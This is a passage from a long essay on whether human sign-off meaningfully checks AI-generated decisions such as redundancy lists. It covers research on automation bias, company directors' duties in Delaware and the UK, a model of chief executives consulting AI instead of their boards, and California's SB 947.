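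Green wanted to move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case. A company has no electorate, but the distribution firm could still test its oversight by slipping ten plainly wrong names into a trial list and counting how many its managers caught. If they caught two, the firm could not justifiably tell a tribunal that managers check the software.

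### How well people check machines

Psychologists studied how people oversee automated systems long before chatbots, mostly with pilots and control-room staff. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other information, leads people to act on bad advice and miss problems that the aid doesn't flag. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it. They found a related problem, complacency, when people had to monitor a machine while doing other work. A depot manager who approves an AI-generated redundancy list between deliveries is in a similar position.

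Wrong advice can mislead human reviewers whether they think it comes from an AI system or a person. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, and labelled the advice as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate under either label. A manager may approve a consultant's recommendations just as readily as an AI system's.

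#### Recruiters, consultants and executives

In an experiment closer to the decisions companies make, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI of differing quality (*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 2022). Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Improving the software may therefore weaken the human check, although the firm could still benefit overall if the software became good enough.

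Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, so did the participants, and they followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. The participants were recruited online and had nothing at stake, so a personnel officer who might have to defend the choice could be more careful.

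AI can worsen the judgement even of skilled professionals. A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and other researchers with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group included a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without GPT-4 reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. José Parra-Moyano and colleagues (2025) asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price, then either consult ChatGPT or talk to one another before revising their forecasts. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse. Current models make fewer mistakes than the older ones in these experiments, but on Dell'Acqua's evidence that could make people less inclined to look for the mistakes that remain.

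#### Whether two are better than one

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than whichever of the two was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call a small effect. The shortfall came mainly from tasks that involved making decisions. In tasks that involved creating content, the combination tended to do better than either alone.

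Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and AI did so 73% of the time, but together they reached 90%. In another, AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people only 55%, and together they managed 69%. The people who knew birds could apparently tell when to trust the AI. Those who were poor at spotting fake reviews were also poor at judging when the AI was wrong, so they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

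The choice between packers A and C has no right answer, unlike the tasks with photographs and fake reviews, so this result doesn't support automating redundancies on the grounds that managers only get in the way. The meta-analysis is, however, evidence against relying on a manager's review to catch factual errors, such as medical leave recorded as absence, if the software is already better than she is at finding them.

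#### Where reviewers helped

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, helped by a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

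Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm's decisions would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers reduced the gap to 9%.

This is nearly the opposite of Wilson's result, in which people copied a biased system. The most likely explanation is that the hotline workers knew things the score left out. They had spoken to the caller, could look up the family's records, and made such decisions every day. Wilson's participants had only a few résumés and a recommendation. A warehouse manager who knows her staff more closely resembles the hotline workers, while a personnel officer at head office who sees only names and scores more closely resembles Wilson's participants.

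Human review may also improve if managers decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other designs that made people think before relying on AI. The designs reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. A firm that wanted real review might therefore have to require a procedure its managers would dislike.

### Approving without the grounds

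Suppose an executive at the pharmacy chain is considering whether to close its village branch. She may check everything in the briefing paper and still not know enough to justify her decision, if doubts about closing the branch disappeared before the paper reached her. Hill calls the loss of such doubts and conditions "qualification attrition".

| Stage | Text that goes to the next person |
|---|---|
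| Analyst's report | Closing saves £15,000 a year if three-quarters of customers move to the town branch. That share comes from a suburb where most people drive. The village pharmacist thinks it is far too high. |
| AI summary | Closing saves about £15,000 a year, assuming most customers move to the town branch. |
| Manager's briefing | Closing saves about £15,000 a year, and customers can use the town branch. |
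| Executive's decision | Approved. |

The AI summary is accurate, and the manager shortened it as most managers would. But in the briefing the executive reads, an assumption appears as fact and the pharmacist's objection is missing. However long she studied the briefing, she would not learn from it that many of the villagers have no car. More time would have helped Cigna's doctors, who had files to open, but it would not help her unless she asked for the original report.

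Length is not the problem in Hill's theory. A one-line summary that kept the words "if people without cars can get there" would have given her what she needed, and she could have missed those words in a fifty-page report.

Hill's remedies are meant to keep the executive aware of such conditions. A company should set limits on what each AI output is for, so that nobody treats a summary as a verification. It should trust each source according to its record on that kind of task. Somebody with independent knowledge, such as the village pharmacist, should challenge the recommendation, because a model asked to argue the other side may reuse the same mistaken assumption. Whoever approves the recommendation must be able to see the reasons for it and to refuse it. Hill thinks an executive can approve a policy in advance instead of inspecting every output, but the executive then needs to know the assumptions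 behind the policy.

Hill predicts that giving the approver better access to the grounds for a decision, while keeping her power to intervene, will do more for accountability than adding another formal approval. He says he has not tested this or any other part of the theory. He suggests testing it by giving executives the same analysis with and without its caveats, and by following real recommendations from draft to draft. Such studies would also have to include summaries written by people, since a hurried human assistant may drop as many caveats as a language model. Hill accepts that his prediction would be weaker if formal approval worked just as well.

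### Managers out of practice

Even a well-designed review may get worse over the years. Natarajan Balasubramanian, Yang Ye and Mingtao Xu argued in the *Academy of Management Review* in 2022 that replacing people's decisions with machine learning changes how an organisation learns. When twenty depot managers each handle redundancies in their own way, some discover things the others can copy. If one system handles them all, the firm has fewer approaches to compare and fewer people who understand why an approach works. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu expected such firms to become more short-sighted, concentrating on what the system already does well. Balasubramanian later worked with Lindebaum on the theory that individual managers lose practical wisdom in a similar way.

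Both papers are theoretical, but Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how well 19 experienced doctors spotted growths during colonoscopies without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced AI for that task. The doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

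The evidence for office work is thinner. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, and those with more confidence in generative AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. Hill rightly points out that such a survey doesn't establish that AI caused a decline. Lost skill would also be much harder to detect in a manager than in a doctor, because redundancy decisions have no equivalent of a missed growth.

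Sign-off may weaken the skill it depends on. The hotline workers in Pennsylvania could recognise a wrong score partly because they were used to judging reports. A manager who only approves lists may stop noticing when a name looks odd. The distribution firm could guard against this by having its managers make some of the choices unaided each time, before anyone runs the software, though the software would then save fewer hours.

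### When a signature is a decision

A manager can't judge forty people in one afternoon, with only six minutes for each. The time she needs depends on the decision, but a firm can work out the minimum from how long it takes to read a file and speak to the person's supervisor. She must also be able to postpone the decision if she finds a problem on the last day. In their IMD article, Hoque and his partners call on companies to protect managers' time for deliberation, which in practice means giving them fewer cases or a later deadline.

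She also needs information that the software didn't select for her. With only the scores, she could check no more than the arithmetic. She has to know what the ranking counts, what it leaves out and how uncertain it is, and she needs to see the files of people just above the cutoff. If head office insists on forty dismissals, taking the cancer patient off the list puts someone else on it, and she can't compare the two without seeing both files.

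Authority means a manager can change the result without suffering for it. Amazon said its supervisors could override the system, but such a power means little if using it requires a supervisor to write a report and miss her own targets, while agreeing takes only a click. Hoque and his partners think companies should reward managers who override a system for good reasons. At the least, a firm could ask for the same written explanation whether a manager accepts or rejects a name.

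A record of refusals shows whether she uses any of this. Suppose a careful manager would reject one name in twenty, and that the cases are independent. She would have about a 13% chance of approving everyone on a list of forty (0.95^40), so one list with no rejections proves little. Over 100 names, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If a manager has approved 400 names in a row, either the system is remarkably good or she has not been reading the cases.

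Firms shouldn't set a target for the number of refusals, because managers would then reject a few names for show. The record has to include the reason for each refusal, and the firm should occasionally add names that don't belong on the list to test whether managers catch them. With such a record, Amazon could have told its critics how many names its managers had refused. If Meta's business leaders kept notes of whom they moved on or off the list, and why, an arbitrator could use those notes to test Meta's claim that people made the decisions.

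## What company law asks of directors who rely on AI

If a depot manager signs a redundancy list without reading the files, her employer can question her about it, but fewer people can question the board. Suppose the distribution firm's personnel director brings the forty names to a board meeting and mentions that an AI system drew up the list. The directors approve it in five minutes without asking how the system selected the names.

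Directors have legal duties that seem to forbid handing their judgement to AI, but they owe those duties to the company, so people the company dismisses generally can't sue for a breach. The company can sue, but it seldom does while the same directors run it. A shareholder can sometimes sue on the company's behalf (a derivative claim), but any damages go to the company. Shareholders can also vote directors out. The details depend on where the company is registered.

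### Delaware

Many large American companies register in Delaware. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a "natural person", so a company couldn't give an AI system a seat on the board. But the law only requires that the business be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, so people could hold the seats while leaving most of the weighing of options to software.

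Delaware's courts also defer to boards under the business judgment rule. If most directors have no conflicting interest and they decide in good faith and with due care, a court will not second-guess them, even when the decision turns out badly. A shareholder who argued only that the firm should have kept its longest-serving workers would therefore lose. A better argument would be that the directors failed to take due care because they asked no questions. However, Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

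The directors could also point out that they relied on a report. Under the Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), a law journal article on directors' use of AI, calls this provision a safe harbour.

An AI system probably does not count as an expert. The provision covers any "other person" with professional or expert competence, and a legal commentary on Mondaq argues that AI is not a person in this sense. On that view, directors can rely only on the people who use the system and check its output.

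In the warehouse case a person presented the list, so it was an officer's report even though software wrote it. The directors would probably be protected unless they had a reason to doubt it. Their position would be weaker if they knew the personnel director had checked nothing. The law professor Pierluigi Matera writes in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that Delaware does not protect "blind reliance". A board that hands a task to an AI system and never reconsiders whether to trust it may lose the protection, particularly if the system monitors a critical risk.

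#### The duty to oversee

Directors can also be liable for what they fail to notice. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, a board breaches its duty if it sets up no system for reporting problems, or if it has one but consciously ignores the problems reported. Either way, the claimant has to prove bad faith. William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win (CalCorporateLaw, *Does Caremark Apply To California Corporations?*, 2019).

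On the facts so far, the claim against the warehouse directors would fail, because they receive personnel reports and nobody had warned them about the software. But suppose a tribunal had already ruled against the firm for counting medical leave as absence, and the directors had read the ruling but approved the new list without asking whether anybody had corrected the fault. A shareholder could then argue that they had knowingly let the firm break the law.

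The claim would still be about illegality, so the shareholder would have no grounds to sue over a list that lawfully put speed ahead of thirty years' service, however harsh it was.

AI may make warnings to the board rarer. Matera points out that companies increasingly use it to screen complaints and detect misconduct, so it partly determines which problems reach directors. Directors can't consciously disregard a warning they never received, but they can disregard signs that the screening has failed, such as a sudden drop in alerts or a run of whistleblower complaints about something the system had classified as normal. Matera thinks AI changes how directors prove good faith but not the legal standard.

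#### Officers as well as directors

A personnel director may be easier to sue than the board. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time that a company's officers, like its directors, have a duty of oversight. According to Justia's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the former head of personnel at McDonald's, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. The court let the claims against him proceed. It soon dismissed those against the directors, according to LexBlog's *Court of Chancery Dismisses Claims Against McDonald's Corp. Directors* (2023).

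An officer's duty depends on the job. McDermott Will & Emery's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* explains that a chief executive has to watch the whole company, while some other officers have narrower duties. Redundancies are clearly part of a personnel director's job. If she knew that the software penalised medical leave and did not tell the directors, a shareholder would have a much better case against her than against them.

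In a later case about sexual misconduct at work, the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that harm to employees can support a claim of this kind because it can seriously harm the company. The company receives any damages awarded.

#### How often these claims succeed

According to Legal Dive, virtually no *Caremark* claim survived a motion to dismiss until 2019, and only a handful had done so since. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware case under the doctrine and concluded that it has changed what boards do but rarely makes directors liable. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) says that an oversight suit now follows "virtually every corporate fiasco". This can be consistent with Shiman's conclusion, since shareholders may file many suits but rarely win.

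The claims that survive tend to involve specific legal obligations. One concerned drug-safety rules at the pharmaceutical company Teligent. Another concerned overdraft fees at Regions Bank, where the shareholder had first used a right to inspect company records to obtain nearly 20,000 pages, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action*.

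A shareholder suit over oversight by Boeing's directors ended in a $237 million settlement, which Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* describes as the largest for an oversight claim in Delaware. Shareholders sued again after a panel came off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, and the court dismissed their claims in August 2026. They had argued that frequent reports to the board about manufacturing risks were themselves warnings. The judge agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley. They are partners at the firm that defended Boeing, so they have reason to stress how far the ruling protects boards.

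The Boeing shareholders had not asked the board to sue, so they also had to show that asking would have been futile because too many directors were themselves likely to be liable. This requirement is common in derivative claims.

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI as of May 2026. They expect opaque systems to make it harder for a company to monitor its AI. That opacity could also make it harder for a shareholder to prove what the directors knew.

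### The United Kingdom

British law comes closer to forbidding what the warehouse board did. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". The official notes explain that directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others, "whether by delegation or otherwise". Directors may take advice as long as they decide for themselves whether to follow it, according to *Oscars 2026* (2026), the law firm RPC's guide to directors' duties.

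Directors have a duty to exercise their own judgement, and they don't do so when they approve a list only because software produced it. Whether the software has a "will" makes little difference.

Section 173 has wide exceptions, though. It doesn't stop directors from delegating where the company's constitution allows it, so the board could have left the redundancies to the personnel director from the start. Directors may also act in any way the constitution authorises, so shareholders could perhaps adopt a rule requiring the board to follow a system's ranking. Directors who obeyed that rule would have a defence under section 173.

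Sections 172 and 174 add two more duties. Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they believe in good faith will promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and to "have regard to" employees' interests, among other things. Courts mostly ask what the directors honestly believed. If the directors never thought about the company's interests, a court can apply a more objective test, but a decision to cut costs would usually pass it.

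Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Courts once expected a director to show only as much skill as their own knowledge and experience allowed. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) say that the test now includes an objective assessment, so ignorance of software doesn't excuse a director. Australian directors have a similar duty, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) interprets as requiring them to identify the risks that AI creates for the company, including unlawful acts by AI agents, and to take reasonable steps against them.

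A shareholder in Britain needs a court's permission to continue a derivative claim. The environmental group ClientEarth, a Shell shareholder, failed to get it in 2023 when it challenged how Shell's directors had dealt with climate change. The court regarded how to weigh such considerations as a commercial matter for the directors.

Here are the main claims against those who approved or presented the forty names, all of which belong to the company:

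| Claim | Why it would probably fail | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware: the directors were careless | The business judgment rule protects them, or the charter rules out damages | Evidence that they acted in bad faith |
| Delaware: the directors failed to oversee the software | Nobody had warned them | An earlier ruling or audit that they ignored |
| Delaware: the personnel director failed to oversee it | She may not have known of any fault | Proof that she knew and kept quiet |
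| UK, section 172: the directors disregarded employees | A line in the minutes may be enough to answer it | Minutes that never mention employees |
| UK, section 173: the directors exercised no judgement | They may delegate and take advice | Evidence that they treated the list as binding |
| UK, section 174: the directors were careless | Asking questions might not have changed the result | A fault that one question would have revealed |

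A claimant seeking damages would also have to show that the company had lost money, and redundancies normally save it money. The obvious loss is whatever the company has to pay its dismissed workers, so a shareholder's best case would rest on claims the workers had already won. The man back from cancer treatment might help a shareholder recover from the directors the compensation the company paid him, without ever learning why they approved his dismissal.

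### Four models of the company's interests

Claims about employees depend partly on whose interests count as the company's. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares countries whose company law descends from Britain's and finds four models.

| Model | Examples | What directors must do about employees |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | Australia, Ireland, South Africa | Nothing specific, but they may consider them |
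| Enlightened shareholder value | United Kingdom | Have regard to them in promoting shareholders' long-term interests |
| Stakeholder-friendly | Canada, New Zealand | Nothing specific, but legislation expressly says they may consider them |
| Stakeholder value | India | Act in the best interests of employees as well as shareholders, the community and others |

The paper orders the models by increasing attention to stakeholders, but the order is not exact. British directors must consider employees, while Canadian and New Zealand directors may choose not to. New Zealand added its provision in 2023, and its government has since proposed removing it, partly on the grounds that directors could consider other interests anyway.

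Suppose retraining ten of the forty workers would cost more than dismissing them. Australian directors could pay for the retraining if they thought it served the company, for instance by helping it to recruit. British directors would have to consider the workers' interests, but could then dismiss them to improve shareholders' long-term returns. A Canadian board could give the workers' interests more weight, and Canada's Supreme Court has said directors should treat stakeholders fairly when their interests conflict. Indian directors would have to consider both workers and shareholders, though India's statute does not say whose interests should prevail.

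None of the four models would settle how much a year of service is worth, and none gives employees much power to make directors think about it. India names employees as beneficiaries but does not let them bring a derivative claim. In Britain, according to the paper, a board's decision about AI is probably safe from challenge if the minutes show that the board considered employees "in even the most cursory fashion".

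Some countries make exceptions. South African law lets trade unions and other employee representatives start derivative claims, and a Canadian court can allow any "proper person" to do so. Elsewhere, workers could buy shares and sue as shareholders, but they would have to argue that the company itself had been harmed. Courts would still be reluctant to interfere with commercial decisions.

The paper presents public pressure as more promising. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to replace 45 call-centre workers with a chatbot that one of them had spent years helping to train, and then had to reverse the decision. In Bovens's terms, the public acted as an informal forum and imposed a consequence without any claim against a director. That is encouraging, but the public could see what the bank was doing. Protesting against the weight that a ranking gives to medical leave would be harder,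 because even the board may not know what that weight is.

### A chief executive who asks AI instead of the board

Directors can't question a decision they don't hear about. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI gives a chief executive less reason to consult her board, and shareholders respond by choosing a board less willing to dismiss her.

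In the model, a chief executive works to find a possible deal and then tries to assess it. Nobody can observe how hard the deal is to assess or how able she is. Without AI, she assesses it correctly half the time, and she can check her answer, so she knows when she has failed. She can then ask the board, which is good at assessing deals, but helping her leaves it less time for its other work.

A chief executive who asks the board for help takes a risk, because she shows that she couldn't do the job alone. She then looks less able than an average replacement, so an independent board would dismiss her. If she expects that, she will hide the problem. Shareholders therefore do better with a board that is somewhat friendly to her, even though it will sometimes keep a chief executive it should replace.

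Let *w* be her bonus if the deal succeeds, *B* the value to her of keeping her job, and *h* the probability of success with the board's help, after allowing for the cost of distracting it. Let *p* be the probability that the board is willing to dismiss her. She asks for help only if

*hw* + (1 − *p*)*B* ≥ *B*, which means that *p* can be at most *hw*/*B*.

Now give her an AI system that she can consult in private, and that solves a fraction *k* of the problems she can't. Keeping quiet has become more attractive, because she might earn the bonus and would certainly keep her job. She asks the board only if

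*hw* + (1 − *p*)*B* ≥ *kw* + *B*, which means that *p* can be at most (*h* − *k*)*w*/*B*.

Ferreira and Li illustrate the size of the effect in their graphs with values that are not estimates from real companies. They set *h* at 0.6 and *B* at 0.048, and without AI the best bonus is 0.04. The probability that the board is willing to dismiss her can then be as high as 0.6 × 0.04/0.048, or 50%. If AI solves a fifth of the problems she can't, the best bonus falls to 0.033, because a safer job makes up for lower pay, and that maximum falls to about 28%.

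The company loses value in this case, and the chief executive is no better off. If AI instead improves her own skill, the company gains overall, but monitoring still weakens. The company can then motivate her with a smaller bonus, which also reduces her reward for asking the board. Directors' own use of AI reverses this weakening only if it improves their abilities considerably more than hers. In a post for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira calls that unlikely, since chief executives use AI daily and most independent directors work part-time.

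Several assumptions matter to this result. The company can't see or prevent the chief executive's use of AI, and the board learns about a deal only if she brings it up. The board is better than AI at solving the problems she can't solve, since otherwise she would have no reason to ask it. Severance pay is also limited. Without that limit, the company could compensate her for being dismissed and keep a stricter board. Requiring her to disclose what she had asked AI would weaken the first assumption, and perhaps the result.

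Ferreira and Li don't test whether boards have become friendlier. They cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people who could see an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know", and were right less often. Korn Ferry's *The CEO's Hidden Helper* (2026) reports that chief executives increasingly consult chatbots about major decisions, often quietly, though Korn Ferry sells advice to boards and executives. *AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from INSEAD, argues instead that AI could finally make boards informed and independent enough to do their job. The Hoover Institution describes many boards as "woefully uninformed" about the risks of management's decisions.

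In the model, every problem also has a right answer. No adviser can "solve" the question of whether a pharmacy chain should keep its village branch. But a chief executive with doubts about the branch might take them to a chatbot and bring the board only a confident recommendation. The directors would lose the chance to discuss what the chain is for, and under *Caremark* they couldn't be blamed for ignoring doubts she never mentioned.

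### Whether the existing duties are enough

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the duty to act in the company's best interests is flexible enough for AI, "even if it is rarely enforced". The argument is that broad duties don't go out of date. Section 173, for example, covers a board that lets software decide, even though it doesn't mention software. The duties may also influence directors who will never face a claim. A board that expects to defend itself has a reason to ask how a system works and record the answer, which a shareholder may later obtain.

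This argument is good on process but much weaker on values, because courts have deliberately left those to directors. Two boards might each have a list of forty names. The first commissions an audit of the software, reviews its error rates and records one sentence about employees in its minutes, but never asks why speed counts for more than service. The second spends an hour arguing about what the firm owes its oldest workers and writes down its reasons, but forgets to have the software tested. The first board is legally safer, but the second could give a dismissed worker a better explanation, at least if the software did what the directors thought it did.

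Courts have good reasons for their restraint. Judges don't run companies, and a director who risked a lawsuit over every hard choice might avoid making any. AI didn't create this gap, since a board could always approve a consultant's list without discussing the values behind it. But deference makes more sense when somebody has exercised judgement. The court may be deferring to a judgement nobody made if the weighing was left to software, the personnel director passed on the result and the board approved it.

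Courts could respond by applying different levels of scrutiny to boards' decisions made with AI, a proposal by the law professor Katja Langenbucher that Fagan cites. A court could, for example, presume that directors had exercised business judgement only if they could explain which factors had shaped the system's output and why they accepted it. The court would not have to decide whether the directors were right. The directors would still owe that explanation only to the company and its shareholders, so a dismissed worker who wanted one would have to seek it under employment and data protection law.

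## Laws that require a human to decide

A dismissed worker can't enforce directors' duties, but employment and data protection law may give her rights. California and the European Union both restrict dismissals decided by software alone. How much their laws help her depends on what the person involved in the decision has to do, and on who can take action if that person does nothing.

### California's SB 947

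Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. The bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces the final text in *SB 947* (2026).

The Act covers any "automated decision system", which roughly means software that uses AI, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a person's discretion. The warehouse ranking clearly qualifies, and ChatGPT's answer to a manager who asks which forty people to dismiss probably does too. Calculators and databases don't qualify. The Act applies to public and private employers of any size.

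It completely bans employers from using a system to infer a protected characteristic such as disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it. It also bans using a system to break employment or civil rights law, which adds little because breaking those laws was already illegal.

#### How much the employer relies on the system

The main rules apply to discipline and dismissal, and they depend on how much the employer relies on a system. An employer may not rely solely on a system. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision and the employer must notify the employee. If it relies on the system less than that, neither duty applies.

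The Act doesn't define "solely" or "primarily". Suppose the warehouse manager starts with the bottom forty, reads some files, and swaps two names. Most people would say that the ranking largely determined the list. The firm could reply that the ranking was one of several factors, including her knowledge of the staff, so the firm had no duty to notify anyone. Employers have an obvious reason to describe their systems this way.

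SB 947 doesn't define "termination decision" either. Choosing someone for redundancy ends their job, so it ought to count as one. But California's separate law on mass layoffs gives "layoff" and "termination" different meanings, and an employer might argue that the Act covers only dismissals for misconduct or poor work.

#### Corroborating a score with its own data

The June 2026 version of the bill would have required much more of the reviewer than the final Act does. According to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's analysis of that version, *SB 947* (2026), a human reviewer had to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile information that supported the decision. Under the final Act, the reviewer can use the data that went into the score "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", so the outside information is optional.

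The software might, for example, record 120 days of absence for the man with cancer and rank him near the bottom. An independent investigation would probably have included a conversation with his supervisor, who knew he had been in hospital. Under the final Act, the reviewer can confirm the 120 days in the same absence records the software used and treat that as corroboration of its misleading score.

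If the reviewer concludes that the score is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. Counting protected medical leave against the man may also break other laws, in which case SB 947 forbids it too. But somebody has to notice the problem, and the Act doesn't require the reviewer to look anywhere that would reveal it. It also doesn't require her to have enough time, training or authority to change the result, although the evidence on rubber-stamping suggests these matter a great deal.

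The rule is still better than one that requires only a signature. A manager who approves a list without looking at any data hasn't corroborated anything, so the practice ProPublica reported at Cigna would be hard to defend if a company used it to dismiss employees.

Employers may also do more than the Act requires. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells them that a reviewer "will need to" examine personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews, among other things. The Act lists these only as examples of what supporting information "may include". But the firm represents employers, and cautious clients could well follow its advice to train reviewers and document each review.

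Even a thorough reviewer would check facts. In the case of the three packers, she could confirm every parcel that A and C packed without asking how much hardship should count.

#### What the worker finds out

An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied on the system and that a person corroborated the result. It must also name a human contact and explain that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

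The employer doesn't have to give a reason in the notice. The employee can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data, so packer C could learn that the software had used her output and her family circumstances. She would not necessarily learn her score or the weights. The June version would have given her a copy of the data, the system's output, the supplier's name and any completed assessment of the system's impact.

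C can also ask the human contact for more information, but the Act doesn't require the contact to know why C lost her job. In Bovens's terms, she can question someone but has no clear right to a justification.

#### Proof and penalties

The Act's rule on the burden of proof is its most useful part for anyone who suspects that software made a decision. Once an enforcer shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The employees who sued Meta had trouble with proof because they couldn't rebut the company's account of meetings they hadn't attended. A similar rule would have made Meta produce evidence of how it chose those employees.

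The wording does not clearly cover dismissal. The burden moves once somebody has shown that a system made a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and "deactivation" usually means shutting an app worker's account. The word is probably left over from an earlier version that covered such workers. A court may well read the phrase to include dismissal, especially as the same sentence later mentions termination, but employers could dispute this.

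The dismissed worker can't easily enforce the rule herself. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, says that the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it, with no private right of action. The June version let workers and their unions sue. Employees' lawyers may still try California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for many employment-law penalties on the state's behalf, because SB 947 contains no exemption from it.

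One advantage of public enforcement is that an agency generally isn't bound by an arbitration agreement it never signed, so it could bring a case like Meta's in open court. But the agency has to learn of the case first, and employers likely to break the rules are also less likely to send a notice admitting that they used a system.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each of the forty dismissals counted as one violation, the warehouse firm would owe $20,000, roughly what a manager's time for forty proper decisions would have cost in the earlier example. A firm that expected not to be caught would therefore save money by skipping the review. Enforcers can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the possible remedies, and having to take back forty people would affect a firm much more than the fine.

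### How the bill became narrower

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, included in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he accepted that unregulated systems could harm workers. But he objected that under SB 7 employers had to notify workers before using "even the most innocuous tools" and could not use customer ratings as a system's main source of data. He also wanted to see how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

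CalChamber (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked him for stopping what it called a "sweeping approach" and asked for something more targeted.

Much of this criticism applies to SB 947. Employers have to notify workers only after a decision, and only if they relied primarily on a system. The June version of the bill still restricted the use of customer ratings, but the final Act lists customer reviews among the evidence a reviewer may use. The final Act also leaves out independent contractors, whom the June version protected. Many app drivers and couriers are contractors, and automatic dismissal is particularly well documented among them.

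A coalition of business groups opposed the June version, telling the committee that any "misstep would lead to costly litigation" even for the smallest employers, and that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias. The first objection mostly stopped applying when legislators removed workers' right to sue. The second is more serious, since employers may find it simpler to go back to managers' undocumented hunches than to send notices. But the Act doesn't prevent anyone from using a well-tested system, and it requires very little paperwork.

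Unions, who sponsored the bill, cited the Resume Builder poll to the same committee, but it is weak evidence of how often managers let AI decide alone. McNerney gave a better example, of a software developer in California who was dismissed and locked out of his office by a system with faulty data. He lost three weeks' pay before anyone corrected the error. A ban on relying solely on AI suits a mistake like that, because almost any human check would have caught it.

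After the signing, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory and called SB 947 and several related laws the strongest AI guardrails in the country. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, agreed, but noted that legislators had scaled down some of the laws to get them passed. He quoted Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying employers had previously faced "literally no rules of the road".

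### Article 22 of the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to dismiss someone clearly has such effects.

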